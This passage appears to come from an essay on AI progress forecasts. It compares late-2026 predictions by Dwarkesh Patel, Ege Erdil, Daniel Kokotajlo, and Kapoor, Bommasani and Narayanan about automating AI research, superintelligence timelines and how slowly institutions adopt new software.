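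The cause is probably the training method. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score, so it works best when a computer can produce the score. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the result may take a year to arrive. This choice is close to what Brooks called essential work. If agents stay weak at it, s will fall as they take over everything else, as in the last row of the table.

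### Forecasts from November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast that month. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and conceivably in 2027.

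Patel's two main reasons are METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development, and what AI's rapid progress in fields with checkable answers, above all mathematics, implies for AI research. The second reason is persuasive for the parts of research that can be scored, such as making a training program faster, but less so for deciding what to study. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel responded to a reader who used AI daily at work and objected that nothing like this was happening there. Patel accepted that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, but did not withdraw the forecast.

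Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected slower progress, estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, put the same chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil's earlier *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) argues that experiments need compute as well as ideas, so automated researchers may not be able to accelerate progress on their own, and that AI still lacks several abilities that full automation requires.

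Erdil's forecast is less conservative than it sounds, because a one-in-five chance within about two years is high for an event of that size. He also predicted that AI in 2027 would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with Patel mostly about what happens after the models improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on verifiable tasks and its results on open-ended ones. They argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, because laws, working methods and institutions change more slowly than software.

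Their argument could hold for software productivity even if AI kept improving. If an agent could write a hospital's record system in a day, the hospital still could not use it until doctors agreed on what it should record, staff learned to use it and a regulator approved it. Patel's forecast could therefore come true inside AI companies, which can change their own methods quickly and score much of their work, years before a hospital had ten times as much useful software per hour.
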